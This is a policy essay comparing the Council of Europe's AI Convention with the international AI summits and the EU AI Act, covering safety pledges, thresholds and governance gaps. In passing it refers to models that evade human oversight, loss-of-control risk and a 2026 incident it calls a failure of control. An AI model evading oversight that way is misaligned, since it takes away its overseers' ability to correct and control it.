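The opposing claim, that companies keep their pledges only while it is convenient, has plenty of support. The companies that published nothing have faced no formal penalty, and others rewrote their promises as competition increased. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* gives a reason to expect this. Companies define safety, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results, while rivals can gain an advantage by spending less on precautions.

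But it goes too far to say that the pledges changed nothing. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Those safeguards cost money and annoyed some legitimate users, and in most countries the companies could legally have released the models without them.

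But adding a filter is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning a model. The commitments would be properly tested if a company had a valuable model, inadequate safeguards and a competitor close behind. Anthropic changed its promise about that situation before any such case became public, and Google DeepMind allowed for comparisons with competitors. The evidence suggests that voluntary pledges can secure moderate precautions, but that nobody should rely on them to stop a release.

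A treaty would help with that problem only if it bound the leading companies' home countries and set a limit that applied to all of them. The Convention currently does neither. National and state laws are a closer substitute. California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a vaguely worded framework is harder to violate.

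## How the Paris summit changed the agenda

Ministers at Seoul had planned to have thresholds for severe risk ready before the Paris summit of February 2025, but the Paris statement does not mention thresholds, severe risk or frontier AI. It deals mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy and innovation, and many people who had welcomed the first two summits saw it as a retreat. Its wording gives only limited support to the idea that the shift away from severe risk was a move towards the Convention and its concern with rights.

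### The text

The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), published by the French presidency, has six priorities:

- making AI more accessible, to reduce digital divides;
- making AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy";
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- shaping work and labour markets for the better;
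- making AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- coordinating international governance more closely.

"Safe" is one of seven adjectives in the second priority. The statement mentions safety again in a short paragraph near the end, where the endorsers commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They also promise to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" (roughly, disinformation), which is the only place the statement uses the word "risk".

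The table compares it with the Bletchley text published by the UK government and the Seoul ministers' statement published by the Australian government:

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of "risk" or "risks" | 18 | 22 | 1 |
| Uses of "human rights" | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Severe risk | Possible catastrophic harm, with an agenda for frontier AI | Weapons, models that evade oversight, planned thresholds | None |
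| Access | Digital divide, help for developing countries | Education, resources for small firms and researchers | First priority, with a new platform |
| Labour | Employment as one field where AI is in use | Retraining workers | A priority, with a network of observatories |
| Environment | What AI could do for climate and clean energy | Developers to consider their energy use | A priority, with an energy observatory |

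Counting words is a crude method, but the difference in length probably doesn't explain the fall from 22 to 1, since the Paris statement is about half as long as the Seoul one.

The Paris endorsers were fairly specific about their new subjects. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, founded a platform and incubator for "public interest AI" to support shared data, models and computing power. The endorsers also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency, and wanted a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. These are mostly plans to share resources or gather information, and none limits what a company may do.

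The Paris statement is in some ways less detailed on human rights than the Bletchley Declaration. At Bletchley, governments listed fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias mitigation, privacy and data protection as matters that needed attention, and much of that list overlaps with the Convention's principles. None of those terms appears in the Paris statement, though it does call for AI that is "human rights based" and mentions human rights law, gender equality and consumer protection. The summit text closest to the Convention's title is the Seoul leaders' declaration, which includes democratic values, the rule of law and human rights in a single sentence.

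The Paris endorsers acknowledged the "works" of the Council of Europe in a list of existing initiatives but did not mention its AI Convention, a treaty that had been open for signature for five months. The same list included UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the African Union's AI strategy, neither of which is binding. The omission may have been an accident of drafting, since the endorsers did not name the EU's AI Act either.

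A footnote restricts the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". This supports reading the Seoul phrase "commercially or publicly available" as implicitly excluding military systems.

### The endorsers

The copy of the Paris statement on the Canadian Prime Minister's website lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The French list from the day itself had 57 countries, because it left out Cambodia and printed Estonia twice. It also included organisations such as the Council of Europe, the UN, the OECD, the European consumer group BEUC and the company Hugging Face.

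Six of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration did not endorse the Paris statement: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Of the nine states that signed the Convention on the day it opened for signature, only Norway endorsed the statement. Some of the others, such as Andorra and San Marino, may not have taken part in the summit.

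### The American and British refusals

The United States declined to explain why it did not sign the Paris declaration, according to the Law Gazette. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit fits those reports. In the transcript published as Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He wanted AI free from ideological bias, and he criticised the EU's Digital Services Act and GDPR for burdening companies. But he also promised a "pro-worker growth path" and objected to restrictions that favour established firms, both close to priorities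 in the statement he was turning down. The United States probably objected to the language of inclusion and to joint governance more than to the whole list of priorities.

The British government gave brief reasons for not signing. A spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said the government agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the harder questions of national security. Twycross (2025), a minister answering a question from a member of the House of Lords, repeated this almost word for word five months later and added that Britain had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit.

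Not everyone believed Britain's explanation for not signing the Paris declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. In Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data asked whether Britain was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump" and American investors. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States.

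Britain's security explanation is plausible. Within days of the summit, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, none of which the Paris statement covers. The complaint about practical clarity is less convincing, because the Bletchley Declaration, from Britain's own summit, was hardly clearer on global governance, and a year after Paris Britain endorsed a set of voluntary principles in New Delhi.

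The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris statement, though they had signed the Convention in September 2024. A change of president explains much of the American reversal, since the Biden administration signed the treaty and the Trump administration refused the statement. Britain had the same government both times, but its decisions are compatible. The Convention lets a state exempt its own national security activities, whereas in Paris Britain wanted governments to say more about the threats AI poses to security.

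### The case that Paris was a retreat

*The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, published by Transformer, an AI policy newsletter that had leaked the draft a week earlier, makes the case most fully. It argues that any country that holds back its own AI industry fears losing ground to others, and that only an international agreement can remove that fear. Bletchley had put catastrophic risk on the agenda and Seoul had produced promises about it, so Paris was the place to build on them. Instead, in Transformer's account, President Macron used the meeting to promote French companies. The organisers moved the *International AI Safety Report* to a side event, and the summit's head, Anne Bouverot, dismissed existential risks as "science fiction".

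The computer scientist Stuart Russell called the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Yoshua Bengio, who had led the safety report, wrote that, given the science, leaders needed to take major risks much more seriously, according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign.

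Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted more attention to keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, to security risks (both weapons and AI systems acting autonomously), and to economic disruption. He also argued that governments should enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. Of his three concerns, only security risks are a safety concern in the sense used at Seoul. Keeping democracies ahead is hard to reconcile with the hope, expressed in Transformer, that France would help the United States and China reach agreements.

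The Paris endorsers only noted the commitments companies had made in Seoul, but many companies had published their frameworks by then, so Transformer overstates its case when it says that Paris ignored the Seoul promises entirely. CSIS observes that none of these companies presented its framework at the event, and that they used the stage to launch products. Governments did retreat from their own promise on thresholds.

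### The case for a wider agenda

In *Expert Comment*, John Tasioulas, Ignacio Cofone and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI welcome the summit's change of focus. They argue that talk of "AI safety" at earlier summits had centred on existential threats, while the Paris statement reflected more widely shared concerns, such as sustainability, human rights and above all the future of work. They see conflicts in these areas that governments have to settle, for instance between AI's growing demand for energy and environmental goals. They regret that the leading democracies failed to agree on a common approach to regulation.

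In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that fears of AI escaping human control are speculative and distract from real dangers. He includes among those dangers AI help with chemical or biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and he wants public institutes to keep testing models for them. He also wants the institutes to assess algorithmic bias. He therefore welcomes only the end of the Seoul agenda's concern with loss of control, but the Paris statement also dropped the part of that agenda he supports.

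The part he rejects looks less speculative than it did in February 2025. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a failure of control of the general kind the Seoul ministers had described, though far less serious than human extinction.

Others judged the summit by what it set up. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that institutions and money matter more than statements, and pointed to a coalition for sustainable AI and to Current AI, the new public interest foundation. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, who had criticised the Convention's weak rules for companies, were pleased that the sustainability of AI itself had become a subject of international politics.

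Gaia Marcus, the Ada Lovelace Institute's director, also saw promise in the new foundation and the sustainability coalition. But she complained that the statement had "no tools to ensure tech companies are held accountable for harms" and failed to build on earlier safety commitments. Her reaction is the most convincing of these, because replacing the safety agenda with a rights agenda would have required putting accountability into the text, and no government did so.

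### New Delhi

The declaration from the February 2026 summit in New Delhi continued in the direction set in Paris. Its seven themes, which the organisers called "chakras", include wider access to AI resources, secure and trusted systems, economic growth, science, social empowerment and human capital, according to *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026). The text, reprinted by NewsX, opens with the principle of "welfare for all" and the belief that humanity should share AI's benefits. *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, published by the civil society project CADE, describes the declaration's principles as voluntary.

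The 88 endorsers announced at the close were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). They included the United States and the United Kingdom. The declaration's respect for national sovereignty, which Vikaspedia lists among its main points, may have made it easier for the United States to accept than the Paris text, which stressed joint governance.

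The company promises that made headlines at the New Delhi summit were about money. Fortune put the summit's boost to India at $200 billion, while India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the summit as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits, although most of that shift had already happened in Paris.

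### Rights, safety or investment

The summits clearly moved away from severe risk. It is less obvious that they also moved away from rights, because access and working conditions matter a great deal to the people the Convention aims to protect. Fair working conditions are a right under the European Social Charter, the Council of Europe's treaty on social rights.

The summits treated these subjects as matters of policy, not as claims that a person can make. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute gave Computer Weekly the example of a worker fired by an opaque AI system without explanation. The Convention would require the state to give such a worker some way to complain, at least if the employer was a public body. The Paris statement offers a network of observatories that might study how often such firings happen.

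The speeches and funding announcements at the Paris summit suggest a focus on investment and adoption. France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, announced plans worth €200 billion, three-quarters of it from private companies and investors. CSIS notes that when Macron described a European model of AI, he talked about intellectual property, creativity and protecting children. He did not mention fundamental rights or safety, which had been central to the EU's approach since 2020.

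Tasioulas and colleagues point out that the EU had also recently abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. The EU still ratified the Convention in 2026. It could support both the treaty and the new emphasis on investment, partly because ratification required so little new law.

Some work on safety continued after the summits changed focus, through the scientific report and the network of testing institutes, but heads of government gave it less attention. Some European officials told CSIS after Paris that they were considering asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on existing international bodies.

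### Plans for Geneva

Swiss plans for the June 2027 summit include something for each camp. *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025), from the country's export and investment promotion agency, Switzerland Global Enterprise, reported that one focus would be human rights and fundamental rights, and that Switzerland also wanted to present itself as a hub for research and innovation.

By August 2026 the Swiss government had settled on two strategic priorities, which the Federal Office of Communications published. The first is to use AI to drive "prosperity and progress for all", and the second is to foster its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Human rights and severe risk would both fit under the second, but the wording does not commit the hosts to addressing either. The government has also opposed the parliamentary motion for international rules on severe AI risks.

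digitalswitzerland's *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* describes a national action plan that the business association wants to use to shape the summit's agenda and make Switzerland a trusted place for AI investment.

Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, is coordinating the preparations. The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has promised that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or political outcomes, according to a federal release carried by Berufsbildung Schweiz. Civil society groups want more than this promise. The consultation findings in ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) include calls for openness about how the organisers set the agenda and choose participants, and for a larger role for the Global South. The organisers of the open letter before the Bletchley summit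 had made a similar complaint about closed doors.

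## Whether the two tracks strengthen each other

The Convention and the summits have had little direct influence on each other. Their strongest connection is the EU's AI Act. The EU will carry out the Convention mainly through the Act, which also gives developers of the most capable models duties that closely resemble what companies promised at Seoul. Governments could also use the Convention to exchange warnings about frontier AI or add a protocol on the subject, but they have done neither so far.

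### Direct links

The Convention's Explanatory Report lists seven documents that negotiators took "into account", including the OECD's AI principles and the EU's AI Act. It separately lists three political declarations that only inspired the talks, including the Bletchley Declaration. It is hard to find a clause in the Convention that came from Bletchley. For instance, the preamble's reference to "further instruments", which could one day allow a protocol on frontier AI, already appeared in the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), almost four months before the summit.

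The Seoul leaders did even less for the Convention. In the text published by the Australian government, they name the Council of Europe as one of six bodies or groups they want to work with. They also call for "interoperability" between AI governance frameworks, meaning that different sets of rules should work together, but assign nobody to arrange this.

Canada and Japan signed the Convention during the Paris summit but not at it. The programme for the Council of Europe's *African engagement in global AI governance* (2025) puts the signing at 1 p.m. on 11 February in the Council's Paris office, half an hour before a workshop, a summit side event that the French foreign ministry supported. The Government of Canada's *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the ceremony as "on the margins of" the summit. The summit closed early that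 afternoon, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*.

The summit gave both governments a convenient occasion to sign, but it probably didn't persuade them to, since they had taken part in the treaty negotiations for years. Ginette Petitpas Taylor, one of the Canadian ministers quoted in the announcement, linked the Convention to a coming AI strategy for the federal public service, which has little to do with frontier models.

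South Korea's interest is a more promising sign. It co-chaired the 2024 summit but did not help draft the Convention. In April 2026 it asked for observer status at the Council of Europe's new Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), which looks after the Convention until the Conference of the Parties exists. Egypt made the same request. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), both countries consider the Convention a valuable international reference. Hoxtell reports that Brazil and Chile, which endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, have also expressed interest in becoming observers.

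At the same meeting, the committee admitted 34 civil society and professional organisations as observers, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both work on risks from advanced AI. But the particular interests of the committee's members included quantum technology, neurotechnology, online hate speech, AI companions and robotics, and not frontier models. Observers can raise frontier models as a subject, but they can't vote.

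### Switzerland's double role

Switzerland is preparing both to ratify the Convention and to host the 2027 summit, and some of the same people are involved in both. Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the treaty negotiations, works at the Federal Office of Communications, which is helping to prepare the summit. He became vice-chair of CDNET in April 2026.

Switzerland could use this position to help the Convention. It could invite governments to ratify during the summit, much as Canada and Japan signed in Paris, or put the Convention in the main programme instead of a side event. It could also put the network of testing institutes in touch with the officials who will apply the Convention. None of these steps would require other governments to agree on new rules.

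But a summit host also has to keep the support of as many countries as possible, including China and India, which cannot yet join the Convention. They would find it difficult to accept a final declaration that presented a European treaty as the global standard. Switzerland also cannot easily urge others to ratify a treaty that it will almost certainly not have ratified itself by June 2027.

The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, seems to see the Convention as one tool among many. In remarks reposted by Visit in Rajasthan as *AI can't be regulated by single instrument*, he compares AI to engines, which no single instrument regulates. He lists the Convention alongside technical standards and UNESCO's recommendations. This view allows for both the Convention and the summits but gives neither priority.

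The Council of Europe has not planned its own work around the summit either. Its *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital* (2025) require the committee (CDNET) to represent the organisation's values in forums such as the UN's dialogue on AI governance and the G7's reporting scheme for AI developers, but do not list the summits among the examples. CDNET's study of AI trends that raise human rights issues is due by 30 June 2027, eight days after the Geneva summit ends. If CDNET finished it a few weeks early, ministers could discuss it at the summit.

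### The EU AI Act as a common channel

Most of the AI Act regulates systems according to their use. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses in areas such as recruitment, credit and public benefits. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models regardless of use and adds duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and the European Commission can designate other models.

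The definition of systemic risk combines the two ideas of harm. It covers risks specific to the most capable models that could have a significant effect on the EU market because of how widely people use them, or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. A model could meet this definition by helping someone make a biological weapon or by discriminating against millions of job applicants.

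Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

#### What the code of practice takes from Seoul

The Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025 to help companies comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements. Independent experts led the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the summits' scientific report. The Act required the code to take account of "international approaches", and almost every main commitment from Seoul has a counterpart in its chapter on safety and security:

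| What companies promised at Seoul | What companies promise under the code |
|---|---|
| Assess a model's risks before release and, as appropriate, during training | Assess systemic risks throughout the model's life and report to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time of release |
| Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable | Define measurable levels of risk, based on capabilities, and explain which are acceptable |
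| Describe safeguards, including security for model weights | Put safety and security measures in place |
| Not develop or deploy a model whose risk stays above the threshold | Continue development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable |
| Publish a safety framework | Give the framework to the AI Office, and publish a summary where necessary |
| Explain what part outsiders play | Use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions |
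| Give reasons for changes in approach | Keep a record of how and why the framework has changed |

The code improves on the Seoul text mainly because a regulator can check compliance. The Commission's AI Office sees companies' frameworks and their reports on individual models. A company that quietly replaced "will" with "may", as xAI did in 2025, would have to explain the change to the Office. But the Seoul text is better for the public, because it asks companies to publish their frameworks, whereas the code requires only a summary, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies still choose their own thresholds under the code, so it does not supply the shared limits that ministers planned at Seoul.

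Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral AI also signed, although it had not published a framework under the Seoul commitments. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance with the Act by other means. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer.

#### What happened to rights in the code

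The code is less useful to people concerned mainly with the Convention. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Most of this list would have suited the ministers at Seoul. The first draft, from November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination. In the final version, fundamental rights are one of several broad categories that companies must consider when they look for additional risks. This gives companies much more freedom to conclude that they have nothing serious to assess.

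The Act's incident reporting rules cover rights more firmly, because a "serious incident" can be a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a company learned that its model had seriously contributed to illegal discrimination, it might therefore have to tell the AI Office, even if the model had no dangerous capability in the Seoul sense.

#### Whether the model rules implement the Convention

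The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) calls the Convention and the AI Act "mutually reinforcing". But its examples when comparing the two texts are mainly bans, high-risk uses, transparency and remedies, and do not include the duties for general-purpose models.

A lawyer reading the texts strictly could also argue that the AI Act's duties on systemic risk fall outside the Convention. The Convention defines an AI "system", and the EU's Article 3 declaration, recorded in the Dutch Treaty Database, covers companies that sell, supply or use such systems. The AI Act distinguishes a system from the model inside it, and the duties on systemic risk apply to the model.

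The argument is probably too strict. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report lists "model building" among the activities in a system's life, and the EU's declaration refers to the AI Act as a whole. A chatbot is also a system, so the company that sells it cannot easily separate it from the underlying model. The EU could reasonably cite its rules on systemic risk in its first report to the Conference of the Parties. If it did, the Conference would be discussing the kind of commitments companies made at Seoul.

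Hoxtell describes the EU's arrangements as layered, with the Convention supplying principles, the AI Act setting detailed rules and HUDERIA providing a method of assessment. The code of practice adds material from the summits. The code may also have influence outside Europe, because American companies sell much the same models in Europe as at home.

#### What the postponement means

The EU has since delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, following a Commission proposal in November 2025. They will now apply from December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, credit and public benefits, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

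So the EU has put the rules that resemble the Seoul commitments into effect before many of the rules it needs for the Convention. The postponed requirements include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and, for public bodies in particular, an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. These correspond closely to Articles 14 to 16 of the Convention. Someone refused a benefit with the help of an AI system will therefore have to wait longer for these protections than the AI Office has waited for a company's safety framework.

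The Convention is not yet in force, so the EU is not breaching it. If it took effect as early as April 2027, the EU would have to rely for eight months on data protection law, discrimination law and the parts of the AI Act that already apply. That might be enough, because the Convention leaves its Parties a lot of freedom. But it would be an awkward start for the only Party with a comprehensive AI law, and other governments could cite it as a reason to delay.

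The Convention might also help to protect the AI Act. Once the Convention is in force, the EU will have to explain to other Parties how it addresses AI risks from companies, and it has said that it will do so through the AI Act. The EU could still postpone the Act's rules again, but it would need to show that other laws covered those risks.

### Sharing evidence and warnings

Article 25 gives the Convention's Parties their most direct way to cooperate on the summits' concerns. Its second paragraph requires them to exchange relevant information, "as appropriate", about aspects of AI that could significantly help or harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This includes risks that have come up in research or the private sector. The research exemption in Article 3 does not apply to this duty, so governments would have to consider sharing information even about a model that nobody outside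 the company developing it can use.

Suppose Britain's AI Security Institute tested an unreleased model and found that it could seriously help someone make a dangerous pathogen. If the United Kingdom and Japan were both Parties to the convention, Britain would have a legal duty to consider telling Japan. The Seoul leaders agreed only that cooperation between their institutes "may include" sharing information about models and their risks.

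Article 25's duty to exchange information has several limits. The words "as appropriate" let Parties withhold some information. Britain could also invoke the Convention's national security exception, and would be tempted to for anything related to biological weapons. Governments can share only what they know, and Article 25 does not require companies to tell them anything. Finally, the Convention has only one Party, so there is no other Party to exchange information with.

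Even if every signatory ratified the Convention, membership would remain a problem. Only five of the ten members of the network of testing institutes have signed it, though it would also cover France through the EU. The other four, including South Korea, would take part only if the Parties chose to involve them.

The Conference of the Parties would be a poor place for an urgent warning, because it can meet only if a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks it to. In the pathogen case, one institute could telephone another much faster, and would not need a treaty to do so.

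Article 25 is better suited to harms that build up slowly. A government might discover, for example, that a popular model gives worse advice to speakers of minority languages, or that political campaigns use it to mislead voters. Testing institutes rarely look for such problems, but Parties could use the Convention to ask them to start. The drafters also wanted Parties to involve academics, companies and civil society groups, who often notice these harms first.

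Evidence from the summits could in turn help the Convention. The Conference of the Parties may seek expert advice and consider how new technology affects the Convention. It could request a briefing on the *International AI Safety Report*, so that the Council of Europe would not have to assess model capabilities itself. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope, so it would help less with questions about bias or privacy, but it would still be valuable on manipulation and loss of oversight.

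### A protocol on frontier AI

If the Council of Europe wanted a binding text on frontier AI, it could add a protocol, which is an agreement attached to an existing treaty. The protocol would bind only the countries that ratified it, so willing countries could go ahead without the others. Amending the Convention through its ordinary procedure would require every Party's acceptance, and the drafters intended that procedure mainly for minor changes.

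The Convention's wording has become more favourable to this idea. The drafting committee's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, allowed for extra instruments on the use of AI "in specific sectors". An early Council of Europe draft of the preamble used almost the same phrase. That wording would have suited rules for policing or healthcare, but frontier models do not belong to any one sector. The final preamble refers to "specific issues", which could easily include models that evade human oversight.

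The Council of Europe has moved quickly on a new technology before. Its convention on human rights and biomedicine opened for signature in April 1997, a few weeks after scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. A protocol banning the cloning of human beings opened for signature nine months later and took effect in March 2001.

The ban on human cloning shows that a general rights treaty can acquire a specific ban. But governments had already agreed that nobody should clone a person, and no large industry depended on doing so. Governments do not agree on how much help with weapons an AI model may give before it is too dangerous to release, and the leading developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A protocol would give countries a legal form for a threshold, but they would still have to choose one.

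It would also have to stay within the Council of Europe's remit. Rules on models that put lives at risk should qualify, but rules on military models would not.

No such protocol is being prepared. CDNET has eleven tasks with deadlines up to the end of 2027. Seven are about HUDERIA, and none is to draft a protocol. The committee may propose new standards, so it could recommend a protocol, but negotiations are unlikely to begin before 2028.

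Some recent proposals would create a new framework instead. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes a separate treaty with its own protocols. A core group of countries could adopt a protocol first, but the protocol should eventually apply everywhere so that no country could build systems that endanger the rest of humanity. The plan might include an agency to monitor compliance, a body to settle disputes and a laboratory for joint research.

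Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, proposes a looser arrangement in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026). It would follow the 2015 climate agreement, in which countries make commitments and strengthen them over time, but add elements of nuclear arms control. Her plan includes common definitions of frontier models, thresholds for closer scrutiny, compulsory incident reports and political bodies able to impose consequences on those that break their commitments.

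These proposals would avoid the Convention's two main weaknesses on frontier AI, its membership and its lack of specific rules. They would also be slow. Governments took 23 years to get from the 1992 framework convention on climate change to the Paris Agreement that rests on it. The most demanding parts of both plans also depend on the United States and China accepting outside checks on their companies, which neither has done at a summit.

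### When several forums deal with one subject

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one subject, with none in charge of the others. Kal Raustiala and David Victor developed the idea in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004). Their example was the rules on who controls seeds and plant genes, which came from separate agreements on farming, trade, the environment and plant breeders' rights. Hoxtell applies the term to AI, where the Convention and the summits exist alongside work by the OECD, the UN, the G7 and others.

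Raustiala and Victor expected countries in this situation to start from existing rules made elsewhere, and to shop for forums by taking an issue to whichever institution is likely to give them the result they want. They also expected that when broad rules from different forums fit together badly, countries would work out much of the detail while putting the rules into practice.

Institutions working on AI governance borrow from each other and combine each other's ideas. The Convention's drafters borrowed the OECD's definition of an AI system, and the EU combined ideas from both the Convention and the summits in one law. Forum shopping, in which countries choose the venue that suits them best, is harder to show.

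#### Whether states chose the weaker forum

A government that dislikes binding rules can endorse a summit declaration and appear responsible without ratifying a treaty. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026 but has not ratified the Convention, and neither has any other national government.

One of Hoxtell's interviewees, from a civil society organisation, said that the Council of Europe's strong cybercrime convention had prompted weaker efforts at the UN, because countries that disliked its standards wanted to dilute them. The AI Convention could prompt a similar response if it became influential.

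The timing does not suggest that governments created the summits to undermine the Convention. The treaty talks were already under way when Britain announced the Bletchley summit. Britain welcomed the talks in the summit's summary and signed the Convention ten months later. The United States also signed, after working hard to shape the text. A government that wanted to escape the treaty could have left it unsigned, as several observer countries did when it opened for signature.

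The summits probably make it easier for governments to delay ratifying the Convention. Ministers who are criticised for the delay can point to a declaration they have endorsed. This could matter most in countries where few voters or journalists know the difference between a treaty and a declaration.

#### Whether they compete for attention

Summits attract heads of government and large investment announcements, while the Convention depends on justice ministries and parliamentary committees. Hoxtell notes that the Council of Europe also has budget problems, made worse by Russia's expulsion, and is less visible than the European Commission in debates about AI regulation. A government could in principle put the money and time it spends on a summit toward ratifying the Convention.

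Still, there is little evidence that the summits slowed ratification. The EU needed its own procedures, Switzerland needs new legislation, and American ratification depends mainly on the president and the Senate. None of these obstacles would disappear if the summits ended. Promotion of the Convention has also continued, with CDNET's secretariat counting nearly a hundred activities between the end of the old committee's work and April 2026. At the April meeting, Moldova, Canada and Israel reported on their efforts towards ratification and related domestic measures.

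Competition between topics may be a bigger problem for the summits. When the hosts tried to cover safety, rights, jobs, energy and investment in one meeting, severe risk almost disappeared from the Paris text, and the text added no enforceable protections for rights. Bringing the Convention into the summits would not help if it became just one more topic with its own paragraph.

#### Gaps and different members

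A government that expects the summits to deal with frontier AI may leave it out of its plans for the Convention, while summit hosts may leave rights to the treaty. This division of labour works only if the two tracks together cover everything important, but both largely leave out military and intelligence systems. It is also unclear whether either covers models that only a company's own staff use. The AI Act does not clearly cover those models either, because its duties for models depend mainly on whether a company places them on the EU market.

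The difference in membership was partly intentional. According to Hoxtell, American officials saw the Convention as a way for like-minded democracies to agree on what governments should not do with AI, and as a tool in the contest with rivals such as China. The British invited China to Bletchley because a discussion of catastrophic risk without it would have made little sense. Having both forums is useful because a treaty that admitted China on easy terms might weaken its human rights standards, while a summit limited to democracies could not address every leading developer. But because the memberships differ, countries cannot simply transfer a promise made in one forum to the other.

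#### A test for the two tracks

In *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compare a central institution for AI with several separate ones. A central body could save effort, have more political influence and discourage forum shopping. It could also be slow to create, hard to change, and forced to choose between demanding rules and wide participation. They conclude that a badly designed central institution might be worse than separate ones, and they expected governance to remain fragmented for the time being.

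They recommend watching whether the separate institutions contradict each other, coordinate their work and deal with problems that nobody has taken on. The Convention and the summit declarations do not contradict each other on substance, and they can hardly conflict in law because the declarations create no duties.

The two tracks do much less well on coordination. The links between them are mostly polite references, shared officials and events in the same city, and only the EU has a law that connects the two sets of ideas. They do badly on unsolved problems, since neither has produced a shared threshold for severe risk or clear rules for internal models. A central institution might not have done better, because its members would have been the same countries that disagree about these subjects.

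### Berset and the sceptics

Alain Berset, the Secretary General of the Council of Europe and a former Swiss president, presents the Convention as a defence against falling standards. In Davos in January 2026, he warned of a "race to the bottom" in which governments treat safeguards as friction (Berset, 2026, *Digitalswitzerland WEF 2026 lunch event*). He noted that people were questioning how Europe applies its own AI rules, called the Convention "binding, but flexible", and said he looked forward to Switzerland's ratification.

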